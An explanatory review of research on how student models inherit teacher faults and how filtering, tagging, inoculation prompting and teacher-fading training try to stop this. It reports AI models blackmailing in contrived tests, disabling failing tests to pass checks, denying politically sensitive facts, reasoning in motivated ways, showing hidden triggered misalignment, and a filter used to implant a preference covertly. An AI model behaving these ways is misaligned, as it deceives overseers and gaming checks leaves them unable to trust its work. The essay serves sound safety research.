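A student can acquire a preference from numbers that no teacher wrote. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on nearly 20,000 lists of random numbers. For each number, they estimated whether learning to predict it would push the model towards or away from naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists, but excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers with the strongest estimated push away from elephants, so the copy still saw those numbers but was not trained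 to predict them.

| Numbers left out of the loss | Answers naming the elephant |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 17% |
| 27% chosen at random | 18–21% |
| The 27% most against elephants | 80% |
| The 27% most in favour of elephants | Almost none |

The random numbers seem to push the model in many directions at once, and the pushes normally cancel out. Leaving out some of the numbers upsets that balance. The choice of which numbers to leave out has to fit the model, because the most effective numbers differed between models and even between training runs of the same model.

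A filter can therefore create a trait as well as remove one, because it determines what the student learns from. An ordinary filter is unlikely to create one by accident, since leaving out numbers at random had almost no effect. But someone who controls the filter could implant a preference without adding any examples.

### Gemini's hereditary traits

Lists of numbers are an artificial case, since developers usually train a student on a teacher's answers to ordinary requests. To study what passes through such answers, Google DeepMind compared early versions of two Gemini models, given only supervised fine-tuning, with the finished products, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets scored much the same on most safety tests. In Gemini at least, most of the traits these tests measure seem to come from fine-tuning together with pretraining, the first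 stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Filtering the fine-tuning data is therefore natural to try, but it often fails, and Google DeepMind investigated why.

The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, which it calls hereditary:

- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived test.
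- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

To find where these traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show them. They collected answers to these prompts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and kept the original answers in Olmo's data, which came from two other models. They then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers.

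Date confusion and blackmail appeared when the student learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it learned from Olmo's. The prompts and the student were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers. Across the teachers, including Kimi and GLM, students tended to score higher on a trait when their teacher did.

The team had begun with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The results for these two traits count against most of them.

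| Possible cause | How it would work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint examples, and the student generalises to stronger ones | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated data carry the trait between models with the same starting weights | Unlikely, because these two models had different starting weights |
| A known character | The student learns that it is Gemini and recalls what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in its simplest form, because the three traits behaved differently |
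| An inferred character | The remaining answers suggest an assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
| Unspecified behaviour | No example covers the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Unlikely as the main cause, because changing only the answers changed the trait |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts distort what the student learns, whoever answers them | Unlikely, for the same reason |
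| Pretraining alone | The trait appears whatever the fine-tuning data | Ruled out, because Olmo's answers did not produce it |

The starting weights are one piece of evidence against subliminal learning. Another is that the students blackmailed more often than their teachers but were less confused about dates, so they did not simply move part of the way towards the teacher on every trait.

Negative emotion followed a different pattern, falling when the student trained on Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's but hardly depending on which teacher answered them. The cause may be something in Gemini's fine-tuning prompts, such as conversations likely to provoke frustration, or something missing from them. Pretraining seems to matter too, because Olmo scored much lower than Gemini when both trained on Olmo's data. The researchers did not investigate this trait further.

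### Replacing the answers and dropping the prompts

Mixing the two sets of answers produced the most useful result for a developer. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Google DeepMind's team treated these prompts differently from the rest.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Is the student confused about dates? |
|---|---|---|
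| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| None, because the team dropped the prompts | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |

Gemini's answers to the date prompts were enough to produce the trait, and replacing them was enough to remove it, but dropping them had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail with the 540 prompts that had led to role-play. The team thinks Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios, so a student that learns to role-play like Gemini also learns to blackmail.

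A filter that looked for blackmail would not have selected those prompts. The researchers found them by guessing which groups might matter, and changing the answers in the other groups they tried affected date confusion no more than changing a similar number of random answers. Blackmail was much easier to transmit. Almost every group they tried affected it, including 89 prompts that one of the models had refused to answer. These made up less than 1% of the data, but using Gemini's answers to them raised the rate of blackmail.

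The coding company could keep the tasks on which the older model disabled a test and replace its rollouts. Programmers, or a model without the fault, could write new ones that repair the program or report that the test still fails. If the company deletes the tasks instead, the new model will have to infer from the older model's behaviour on other tasks what to do when a repair fails.

### The same pattern in other models

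*GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes an open replication in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship all passed from teacher to student models, even after filtering. The replication used 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. The teachers and students came from different model families, which makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

The blackmail result closely matches Google DeepMind's. Training a Nemotron model on answers from a Gemma model that blackmailed nearly every time raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from 5% to 26%. Dropping the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing the answers with a safer model's cut it to 9%. The trait did not pass to a smaller Qwen student, so transfer does not always happen.

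A Llama student learned censorship from a Qwen teacher even though the training data barely touched on it. The teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A classifier flagged only four of the teacher's 20,000 training answers as relevant. Trained without those four, the student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with an honest model's answers reduced the denial rate to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with the Qwen teacher's answers raised it to 48%.

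Motivated reasoning, in which a model looks for reasons to justify what it already prefers, can also pass to a student. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made excuses for breaking a rule against them. Students from three model families all became motivated reasoners. In one set of training data, the teacher chose between a gamble and a guaranteed reward when the rules allowed either. No answer in that set broke a rule, so a filter for broken rules would have deleted nothing, but a student trained on it could still rationalise breaking a rule later.

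There is at least one clear counterexample. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions. The students improved at finance but were no more censored than the American model they started from. Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, which offers finance models of this kind, so they have an interest in the result. It is still plausible, because financial problems reveal less about how a teacher handles politics than 20,000 varied requests do. The students had also learned how to answer political questions before this training began, unlike the pretrained Llama model in the replication.

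### What the student learns from the remaining data

The replication found evidence against the simplest explanation for these failures, which is that mild examples of the trait remain. A filter may delete every outburst of despair but leave hundreds of slightly gloomy answers. To test this, the replication deleted every answer that an automatic judge had flagged in any of several passes. This raised the number of deleted answers from 1,011 to 1,988, and most of the additional ones were borderline. But the student's average score for negative emotion fell only from 0.68 to 0.63, which could be chance. The test doesn't rule out the explanation, because any filter could leave fainter examples that are enough to pass on the trait.

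A second explanation is that the student infers a whole character from its training data. During pretraining it has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning narrows down which kind it should be. Some invented numbers show why replacing answers would then work better than dropping them. Suppose the student starts with even odds between a character that is confused about dates and one that is not. Each of the 9,266 answers that do not mention a date makes the confused character 0.1% more likely relative to the other. Together they raise the odds to

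1.001^9266 ≈ 10,500 to 1

in its favour. Dropping the 734 date prompts leaves these odds untouched. But if another teacher answers those prompts, and each of its answers favours the other character by 2%, the odds are divided by 1.02^734, or about 2 million. They end at about 200 to 1 against the confused character.

Google DeepMind found mild support for this view. When it mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as if each answer contributed a little. However, the student does not need to identify itself as the teacher to pick up the teacher's traits. In the replication, deleting every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but did not reduce the negative emotion it expressed.

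If no example shows the student what to do in some situation, it has to generalise from something else. This could also explain why the rest of the teacher's answers have so much influence. The results on China fit this explanation well, because 660 direct examples outweighed 20,000 indirect ones, whichever way the direct ones pointed. Pretraining alone does not account for date confusion or blackmail, since neither appeared after training on Olmo's answers.

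The last two explanations work together. The remaining answers suggest how the teacher would behave, and the gap left by the deleted examples makes the student more likely to rely on them. This would also explain why Yu and colleagues' students, which had less of a gap to fill, did not become censored. Nobody has yet identified which features of the remaining answers carry these traits.

### Finding what to delete

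People can only delete harmful data they recognise, and reading the data may not be enough to recognise it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects on a model. It produced 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours such as recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers read 64 of the datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Most real training data should be easier to judge, because the system looked for hard cases. But Ye and colleagues also cite a real example, a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

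Another way to find the responsible data is to measure how each example changes the model. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, scored lists of numbers by their estimated effect on a student's favourite animal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the highest-scoring 10% of tokens were enough to produce the full preference for dogs. The scores worked less well for elephants, and the team could not explain why. Removing individual tokens was more reliable than deleting whole lists, probably because the influential tokens are spread thinly across the lists.

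These scores also require the developer to know which trait to look for. Rosser and colleagues report a method that identified an unknown trait in data that researchers had deliberately contaminated. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) instead looks for unknown traits in the student's weights. If a teacher has a hidden trait, training the student on the teacher's outputs for several unrelated tasks should change the student's weights partly in a common direction, which the developer can then identify and block.

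A developer can also limit subliminal learning without finding its source. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a KL penalty during training. The penalty greatly reduced the transfer of traits while keeping most of what the student learned about its task, and it worked better early in training than late. Using a student from another model family is a simpler precaution, but it would not have prevented the transfers in the replication.

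### Where deletion works

Deletion is most promising for keeping a model from acquiring specific knowledge. Weckbecker and colleagues note that it is one of the few methods that still work when somebody later tries to restore what the developer removed. A model can hardly infer the steps for making a particular poison from unrelated answers, though it can infer a teacher's general attitude from them.

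Even here, deletion may work better in combination with other methods. *DETER* (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of small language models by filtering documents and training the models to suppress that knowledge. In a model with 113 million parameters, suppression alone made the knowledge harder to restore. Combining suppression with filtering also made it harder to restore, with less damage to the model's general ability. However, filtering removed some useful text by mistake.

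A perfect filter can stop the data from making a student's behaviour worse, but it does not correct behavioural faults the student already has. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. One-tenth of the training data was labelled examples of cheating, and the filter removed every example that contained cheating. After training, the model cheated about 30% of the time when prompted to, the same rate as before.

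The model trained with the paper's own method never cheated in this test and solved as many tasks honestly. The method keeps the labelled cheats in the training data, but confines what the model learns from them to one part of the network, which the developer then removes. Keeping the bad examples therefore worked better than deleting them, provided that something marked them as bad. A label in the text of an example can sometimes serve the same purpose.

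## Labelling flawed examples so that the flaw is not learned

The company could also keep the rollouts in which the older coding model disabled a test, and label them as flawed when training the new model. Even infants can use such labels. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), 20 infants watched an adult perform two-step actions on objects that made something interesting happen. The adult marked some actions as deliberate by saying "There!" and others as accidental by saying "Woops!" The infants then copied almost twice as many of the deliberate actions as the accidental ones.

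The label reduced copying but did not eliminate it. The demonstrator, who knew which actions were mistakes, supplied the label. The older coding model's reports contain no "Woops!" after a disabled test, so the company has to add the label itself.

### Quality tags

An early way to label a language model's training data was to tag each piece of text as good or bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this during pretraining:

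1. An automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code.
2. A tag before each one marks it as good or bad, depending on whether its score passes a threshold.
3. The model learns to predict the text together with the tags, and so learns what kind of text follows each tag.
4. In use, the developer starts the model off with the "good" tag.

The experiments used tags to train small models, with 124 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, private information or badly formatted code. Compared with ordinary training, tags reduced a classifier's average toxicity score for the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

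Korbak and colleagues also tried deleting the documents with the worst scores. This made the models' output nearly as clean as tagging did, and cleaner for code formatting. But in two of the three tasks, deletion reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's text diverged from the much larger GPT-3's. However, the model trained on filtered code solved more programming problems than the one trained with tags.

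If a model fitted its data perfectly, tagging bad text and deleting it would lead to the same behaviour, because the text tagged "good" is the text that a filter with the same scorer and threshold would keep. The scorer's mistakes therefore matter equally in both methods. The advantage of tagging is that the model can still learn other things from the bad text, such as grammar, facts and programming.

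Tags worked better when they were present throughout pretraining than when they appeared only in the second half. On private information, the model with tags throughout scored 0.0013 and the other scored 0.0018, where lower is better. The model with tags throughout also resisted hostile prompts better, although the prompts kept getting more effective through all ten rounds of the test.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a single tag at random positions in unsafe training text, and only there. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure steers it away from continuations in which it is likely to produce the tag.

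### Inoculation prompting

A label can also be an ordinary instruction. In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not show it later. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, in two papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting*. For the coding company it would work like this:

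1. Keep the older model's rollouts as they are.
2. Add an instruction to each task that asks for the fault, such as "If a test fails, switch it off."
3. Train the new model on these rollouts by supervised fine-tuning.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model, or replace it with one that asks for honest repairs.

When the prompt tells the model to disable tests, a rollout that does so is an example of following instructions, so training on it is less likely to teach the new model to disable tests unasked.

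In a similar test, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that cheated by returning the answer that one visible test expected, then checked the programs it wrote against that test and two hidden ones. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It probably still learned from the cheating programs how to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in another programming language, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use does not fully explain the benefit.

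Tan and colleagues showed that the method can separate two habits that always occur together in the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later replied in Spanish but almost never in capitals.

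The instruction has to describe the fault that the model should not learn. Models trained to write insecure code often become misaligned on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, but the models still wrote insecure code. Such an instruction might protect the new coding model's general character without stopping it from disabling tests.

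Small changes in wording can also matter. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it always agreed with the user's answer to a mathematics problem. Telling it during training to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

### Why asking for the fault might prevent it

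Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. If a model gives an action probability p, one training example of that action raises the action's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the new model would disable a failed test 1% of the time without being asked and 80% of the time when told to. The instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.20.

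An experiment with invented characters supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob." Although this prompt doesn't mention a language, it kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish by default about as well as a prompt that asked for Spanish directly. A similar prompt about Alice, who wrote in capitals, was less effective at keeping the model from learning to use capitals.

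Wichers and colleagues also found that the prompts that most often produced the fault before training tended to be best at preventing it afterwards. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests but did not hold in a fifth. In that test, none of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, yet several protected it from learning to cheat. If those prompts did not make cheating any more likely, lower surprise cannot be the whole explanation.

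Alternatively, the model may learn to reproduce the fault only when the instruction is present. The protection would then last until somebody used that instruction again, or one like it.

### When the instruction returns

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this weakness in several experiments. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching facts about Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same unusual format as those answers. They also trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Nine of them almost never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt, but claimed to be him nearly every time when it was included.

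Other prompts also brought the character back, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought it back. A developer therefore cannot easily predict which sentences will bring back a fault.

The risk depends partly on who wrote the examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under that prompt, 21.6% of the trained model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned when Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The coding company's situation matches the first case, because its examples come from another model.

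Including the teacher's reasoning may help. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned replies 18.4% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 3.1% of the time when the answers came with reasoning that explained why they were wrong. But after training on the same answers with the reasoning removed, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to remove the trigger with a further round of training. The researchers restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as it does without the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to produce the harmful behaviour in the first place, perhaps because models refuse such requests. The team produced more of this behaviour by asking the model to play a villainous adviser.

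### When clean examples make the fault stronger

Developers usually mix flawed examples with clean ones. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that the clean examples can strengthen the fault rather than dilute it.

The flawed examples showed an assistant doing small tasks by exploiting the stated marking criteria instead of doing the work well. Each came with an inoculation prompt that gave passing the grading script as the only goal. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to other tasks of the same kind, with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Every training set had 970 examples. After training, the team asked the models unrelated questions.

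| Qwen3-8B | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3% |
| Trained on flawed examples only | 6.7% |
| Trained on 20% flawed and 80% clean examples | 15.7% |

The mixture contained only a fifth as many flawed examples, yet it more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training, so the protection still held in ordinary use. But the inoculation prompt had become a much stronger trigger for misaligned answers. The trained models' figures under the inoculation prompt are averages of the highest rate from each of three runs, so they may overstate the effect at the end of training.

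The clean examples had the strongest effect when they resembled the flawed ones. The team kept the flawed share at 20% and replaced the clean examples with other common datasets. With general instructions, 9.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 8.8% with coding tasks, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with mathematics problems. The rate with mathematics problems was no higher than with the flawed examples alone.

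Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with a harmless habit. They trained models to call birds by outdated names from an 1838 book, always in reply to a user called Michael. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's other questions as if it lived in the 19th century only 8.1% of the time. When the team added examples in which other users received names still in use today, the rate rose to 71.9%.

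### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model learn which feature of the flawed examples goes with the fault. The flawed examples all share a kind of task and an inoculation prompt, so either could explain the fault. Clean examples have the same kind of task without the fault, which makes the prompt the better explanation.

Their regression model makes this precise. Let t be the part of the fault that training attributes to the task, and g the part it attributes to the prompt. With n flawed and m clean examples of the same kind, training minimises

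n(1 − t − g)² + mt² + at² + cg².

The first term is the error on the flawed examples, where t and g should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean ones, where t should be 0. The last two are penalties for moving away from the original model. The team assumes that the task is a much more prominent feature than the prompt, so attributing the fault to the task takes a smaller change and a is much smaller than c. The solution is

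g = 1 / [1 + c/n + c/(a + m)].

Unrelated questions contain the prompt but not the task, so only g affects the answers to them. The team uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, which gives these values:

| Flawed examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the prompt (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 194 | 776 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 970 | 3,880 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

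If all the examples are flawed, the model ties nearly everything it learns to the task, and the prompt has almost no effect on unrelated questions. Replacing four-fifths of the flawed examples with clean ones triples g. Adding clean examples without removing any flawed ones raises g much further. If the clean examples are less similar to the flawed ones, each counts for less, so m in the formula becomes qm, where q is between 0 and 1.

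Psychologists have a similar account of how animals learn. If a light and a tone always come before food, the animal may associate the food mainly with the light. Showing the light without food weakens that association, and the animal's association between the tone and food can then grow stronger when the light and tone appear together again. Clarke and colleagues compare their clean examples to the light on its own.

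The model reproduces the general pattern but is only a hypothesis about what happens inside a language model. It does not explain why enough flawed examples sometimes teach the fault without any clean ones. The experiments used small models, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is in the largest ones.

### Testing the mixture

These results mean a developer cannot judge whether a dataset is safe without considering what else the model will train on. If the company trained a trial model on the labelled rollouts alone, it might find almost nothing wrong, then create a trigger by adding its ordinary coding data. Testing the final model only with ordinary prompts would also miss the trigger.

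Mixing in clean data can hide a fault even when nobody has labelled the flawed examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers like code. The code format had become a trigger, although the developers had not intended it as a label.

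### Labelling compared with deletion

| | Deletion | Quality tags | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Only the examples that seem sound | All the examples | All the examples |
| What the developer must know | Which examples are flawed | Which examples are flawed | What the flaw is, well enough to ask for it |
| Main risk | The remaining examples pass on the trait | The scorer tags a flawed example as good | A similar instruction brings the flaw back |

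Deleting flawed examples is safer when they contain dangerous knowledge, because a model trained on labelled examples still learns that knowledge. Labelling is more attractive when the examples also teach something useful. A rollout in which the agent finally disables a test may still include hours of good programming, and it often comes from a hard task for which the company has few other examples.

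Inoculation may also help where a filter has nothing visible to delete. Tan and colleagues found early evidence that it can reduce subliminal learning.

Inoculation requires knowing only what the flaw is, so the coding company could add the same instruction to thousands of rollouts without inspecting them. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompts did not significantly reduce performance on the intended task when the training examples were clean, though in one of two further tests the model became worse at following instructions in general.

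Using the instruction everywhere would also remove the contrast between labelled and unlabelled rollouts that strengthened the trigger in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. But the company's other training data would still lack the instruction, and even general-purpose examples provided enough contrast to have some effect. The instruction could also make deliberate misuse easier. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour on request. The company would need to test the finished model on failing programs with the instruction, without it, and with other instructions that customers might write, such as "Just make the tests pass."

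## When to move from copying to learning from results

Once the new coding model can write working programs, it can stop copying the older one and learn from the results of its own practice, which may make it better than its teacher. Switching too early wastes time on mistakes the teacher could have helped it avoid, while switching too late may leave it with more of the teacher's faults. Animals face the same choice as they gain experience.

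### Bats and cranes

Fringe-lipped bats find frogs by listening for their calls. Arbon and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained bats to associate an artificial sound with food. The sound led to food every time for some bats and only half the time for others. When a companion then fed at a different sound that always led to food, the bats trained on the unreliable sound were more likely to switch to the new one. Bats that heard the new sound without a companion were less likely to approach it, so having an unreliable sound was not enough to make them switch.

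According to Arbon and colleagues, evening bats that had foraged unsuccessfully were also more likely to follow well-fed bats on their next trip, and they gained weight compared with bats that kept foraging alone.

Whooping cranes rely less on others as they get older. *Ontogenetic shifts from social to experiential learning drive avian migration timing* (Abrahms, Teitelbaum et al., 2021) analysed 16 years of satellite tracks from 105 cranes reintroduced to eastern North America. Cranes migrate in groups and tend to fly south faster when they meet deep snow. One-year-olds responded to snow more strongly if they flew with older birds. Among adults, a bird's own age predicted its response better than its companions' ages did. Older birds also met less snow over a migration, nearly two metres less in total for each year of age.

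Experience may also help cranes improve on the route they inherited. In *Experience drives innovation of new migration patterns of whooping cranes*, Teitelbaum, Converse and colleagues (2016) found that groups with older birds established new wintering sites closer to the breeding grounds.

But experience did not make up for every kind of early training. Some cranes had learned their first autumn route by following an ultralight aircraft, and others by following older cranes. For the same increase in snow, hand-reared birds that had followed cranes sped up by an extra 25 km a day with each year of age. Birds that had followed an aircraft gained only about 1 km a day, which could be chance. They had learned the route from following the aircraft, but probably not how to adjust to the weather. The training method made no clear difference in spring, when no aircraft had led them. The programme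 used the two methods in partly different years, so other differences between the birds may have contributed.

### Learning when to copy

A learner does not need a built-in rule for when to stop copying. *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) models two learners that take turns guessing which of two states the world is in. Each receives a strong or weak clue, and the one that guesses second also sees the first one's choice. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The learners become more likely to repeat whatever earns more.

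When the two states were equally likely and the clues were noisy enough, the second learner learned from reward alone to "copy when uncertain": it copied the first only if its own clue was weak and pointed the other way. Pairs earned up to 14% more than a learner on its own. When one state was more likely, the second learner learned other rules, such as copying only when a weak clue pointed to the less likely state.

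The model also shows how long a learner takes to change its habits. In one version, the learner can calculate the average reward of each action in each situation, as if it had an accurate internal model of the world. Each step then multiplies the odds of one action over another by

exp(0.25 × difference in average reward).

Suppose a learner copies 99% of the time and would do better to copy 1% of the time. It needs about 37 steps to switch if the reward for not copying is 1 higher than the reward for copying, but about 3,700 if the difference is 0.01. Barfuss and colleagues found this kind of slowdown wherever the best strategy was about to change. It lowered the reward very little, because the competing strategies had almost the same reward at those points. Learners generally reached 98% of their final reward in about a tenth of the time they took to settle on a final strategy. A slow change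 is more worrying if the reward leaves out some of the harm, because two acts with nearly equal rewards can then cause very different amounts of harm.

Learners with an internal model learned about twice as fast in pairs as alone. Learners that relied on trial and error learned about half as fast in pairs, because each acted only about half the time. They still ended with the same reward as the others. These speeds assume that watching another learner takes no time. The trial-and-error learners were also slow to learn about situations they rarely met, which could be a problem for the new coding model if tests seldom fail.

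### Fading out the teacher

Developers can build the handover into the training loss:

loss = L_reward + λ L_teacher.

The first term falls as the student earns more reward, and the second falls as the student matches the teacher more closely. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts. A common choice for the second term is

L_teacher = −Σ T(a) ln S(a),

where T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to action a. This resembles the KL penalty for leaving a reference model, but here the developer intends λ to fall to zero. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues used a loss of this kind in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where a student received help from already trained agents and the weight on matching them changed during training.

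Suppose the teacher is the older coding model, which disables 10% of failed tests. An honest repair earns a reward of 1. Disabling a test earns 0 if the reward function detects it and 1 if it does not. The student with the lowest loss then behaves as follows.

| λ | Tests disabled if the reward detects it | Tests disabled if the reward does not detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 10% |
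| 0.01 | 0.1% | 10% |

If the reward detects disabled tests, the student disables them less often as λ falls, roughly in proportion to λ, but stops only when λ reaches zero. This is because the teacher term, like forward KL, becomes infinite if the student gives zero probability to something the teacher does. If the reward does not detect disabled tests, the student keeps the teacher's habit at any positive λ, as it would under a KL penalty, and at zero nothing in the loss favours an honest repair over a disabled test.

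The simplest schedule reduces λ at a fixed rate, for example by halving it every 1,000 steps. It takes no account of whether the student is ready. Another option is to tie λ to the student's progress, for example with

λ = 1 − (student's score / teacher's score),

and zero once the student has caught up. If the teacher solves 80% of tasks, λ is 0.75 when the student solves 20%, and 0.25 when it solves 60%. This adapts to slow and fast learners, but it relies on the score. A student that learns to disable tests would appear to be catching up, so it would lose the teacher's good examples sooner. An average score can also hide a gap. The student might match the teacher overall by doing better on easy tasks, without having learned to repair programs after a test fails.

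### Letting the learner's estimates decide

A single λ gives the teacher the same weight in every situation, although a learner may be ready to act alone in some and not in others. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) presents a method that sets this weight separately for each situation. The teacher is called an expert in the paper, although its play is only mediocre in the experiments.

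The imitation is implicit because the learner sees how the expert's situation changed but not what the expert did. It fills in each missing action by looking through its own experience for the action that caused the most similar change. While practising, it also looks for an expert example that began in nearly the same situation as its own. If it finds one, it calculates three numbers:

- **D** compares the two actions, using the learner's estimates of how much future reward each will bring. If the expert's action looks better by an amount x, then D = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where k sets how sharply D responds.
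- **w** rises from 0 to 1 as the learner trains more often on similar situations, because early estimates are unreliable.
- **e** measures how confident the learner is about the action it filled in.

The expert's weight is the smaller of D × w and e. Calling this weight Φ, the loss is

Φ × (loss on the expert's example) + (1 − Φ) × (loss on the learner's own experience).

Suppose k is 1, e is high, and the expert's action looks better than the learner's by 2, which makes D 0.88. Early in training, when w is 0.2, the expert's weight is 0.18. The weight rises to 0.88 once w reaches 1. If the learner later finds an action that looks better than the expert's by 2, the weight falls to 0.12.

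In the game Space Invaders, the expert's average weight rose for the first 1.5 million steps, stayed level for another million, and fell almost to zero by the end of training at 5 million. Unlike young cranes, which rely on others from the start, this learner relied mostly on its own experience at first because it could not yet judge whether the expert was worth following.

The team tested the method on simplified versions of five Atari games. In four of them, it scored 24–130% higher than DQN, the standard algorithm it builds on. It did no better than DQN in the fifth, Freeway, which DQN learned well without help. In three games, the team also compared it with methods that only imitate, and none of those beat the expert. In Space Invaders, where the expert scored 95, the new method scored 115 with 15,000 expert examples, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000.

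Trusting the estimates too soon made the results less dependable. When w reached its maximum after 100,000 training updates instead of 150,000 or more, the average score was slightly higher but varied much more between runs.

This method could solve the coding company's problem if the new model's estimates accounted for the harm. The new model would then follow the older one in ordinary programming and ignore it when it disabled a test. But if a clean test report earns the reward, the new model will give the older one a high weight in exactly the situations where the older one is dangerous. That weight may later fall only because the new model has started disabling tests itself.

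### Strong students of weak teachers

A student can also surpass its teacher without seeing any results. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Although the labels contained the small model's mistakes, the larger model was nearly always more accurate than the small one. Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model had already learned much of what it needed in pretraining, so it needed the labels mainly to identify the task.

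They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

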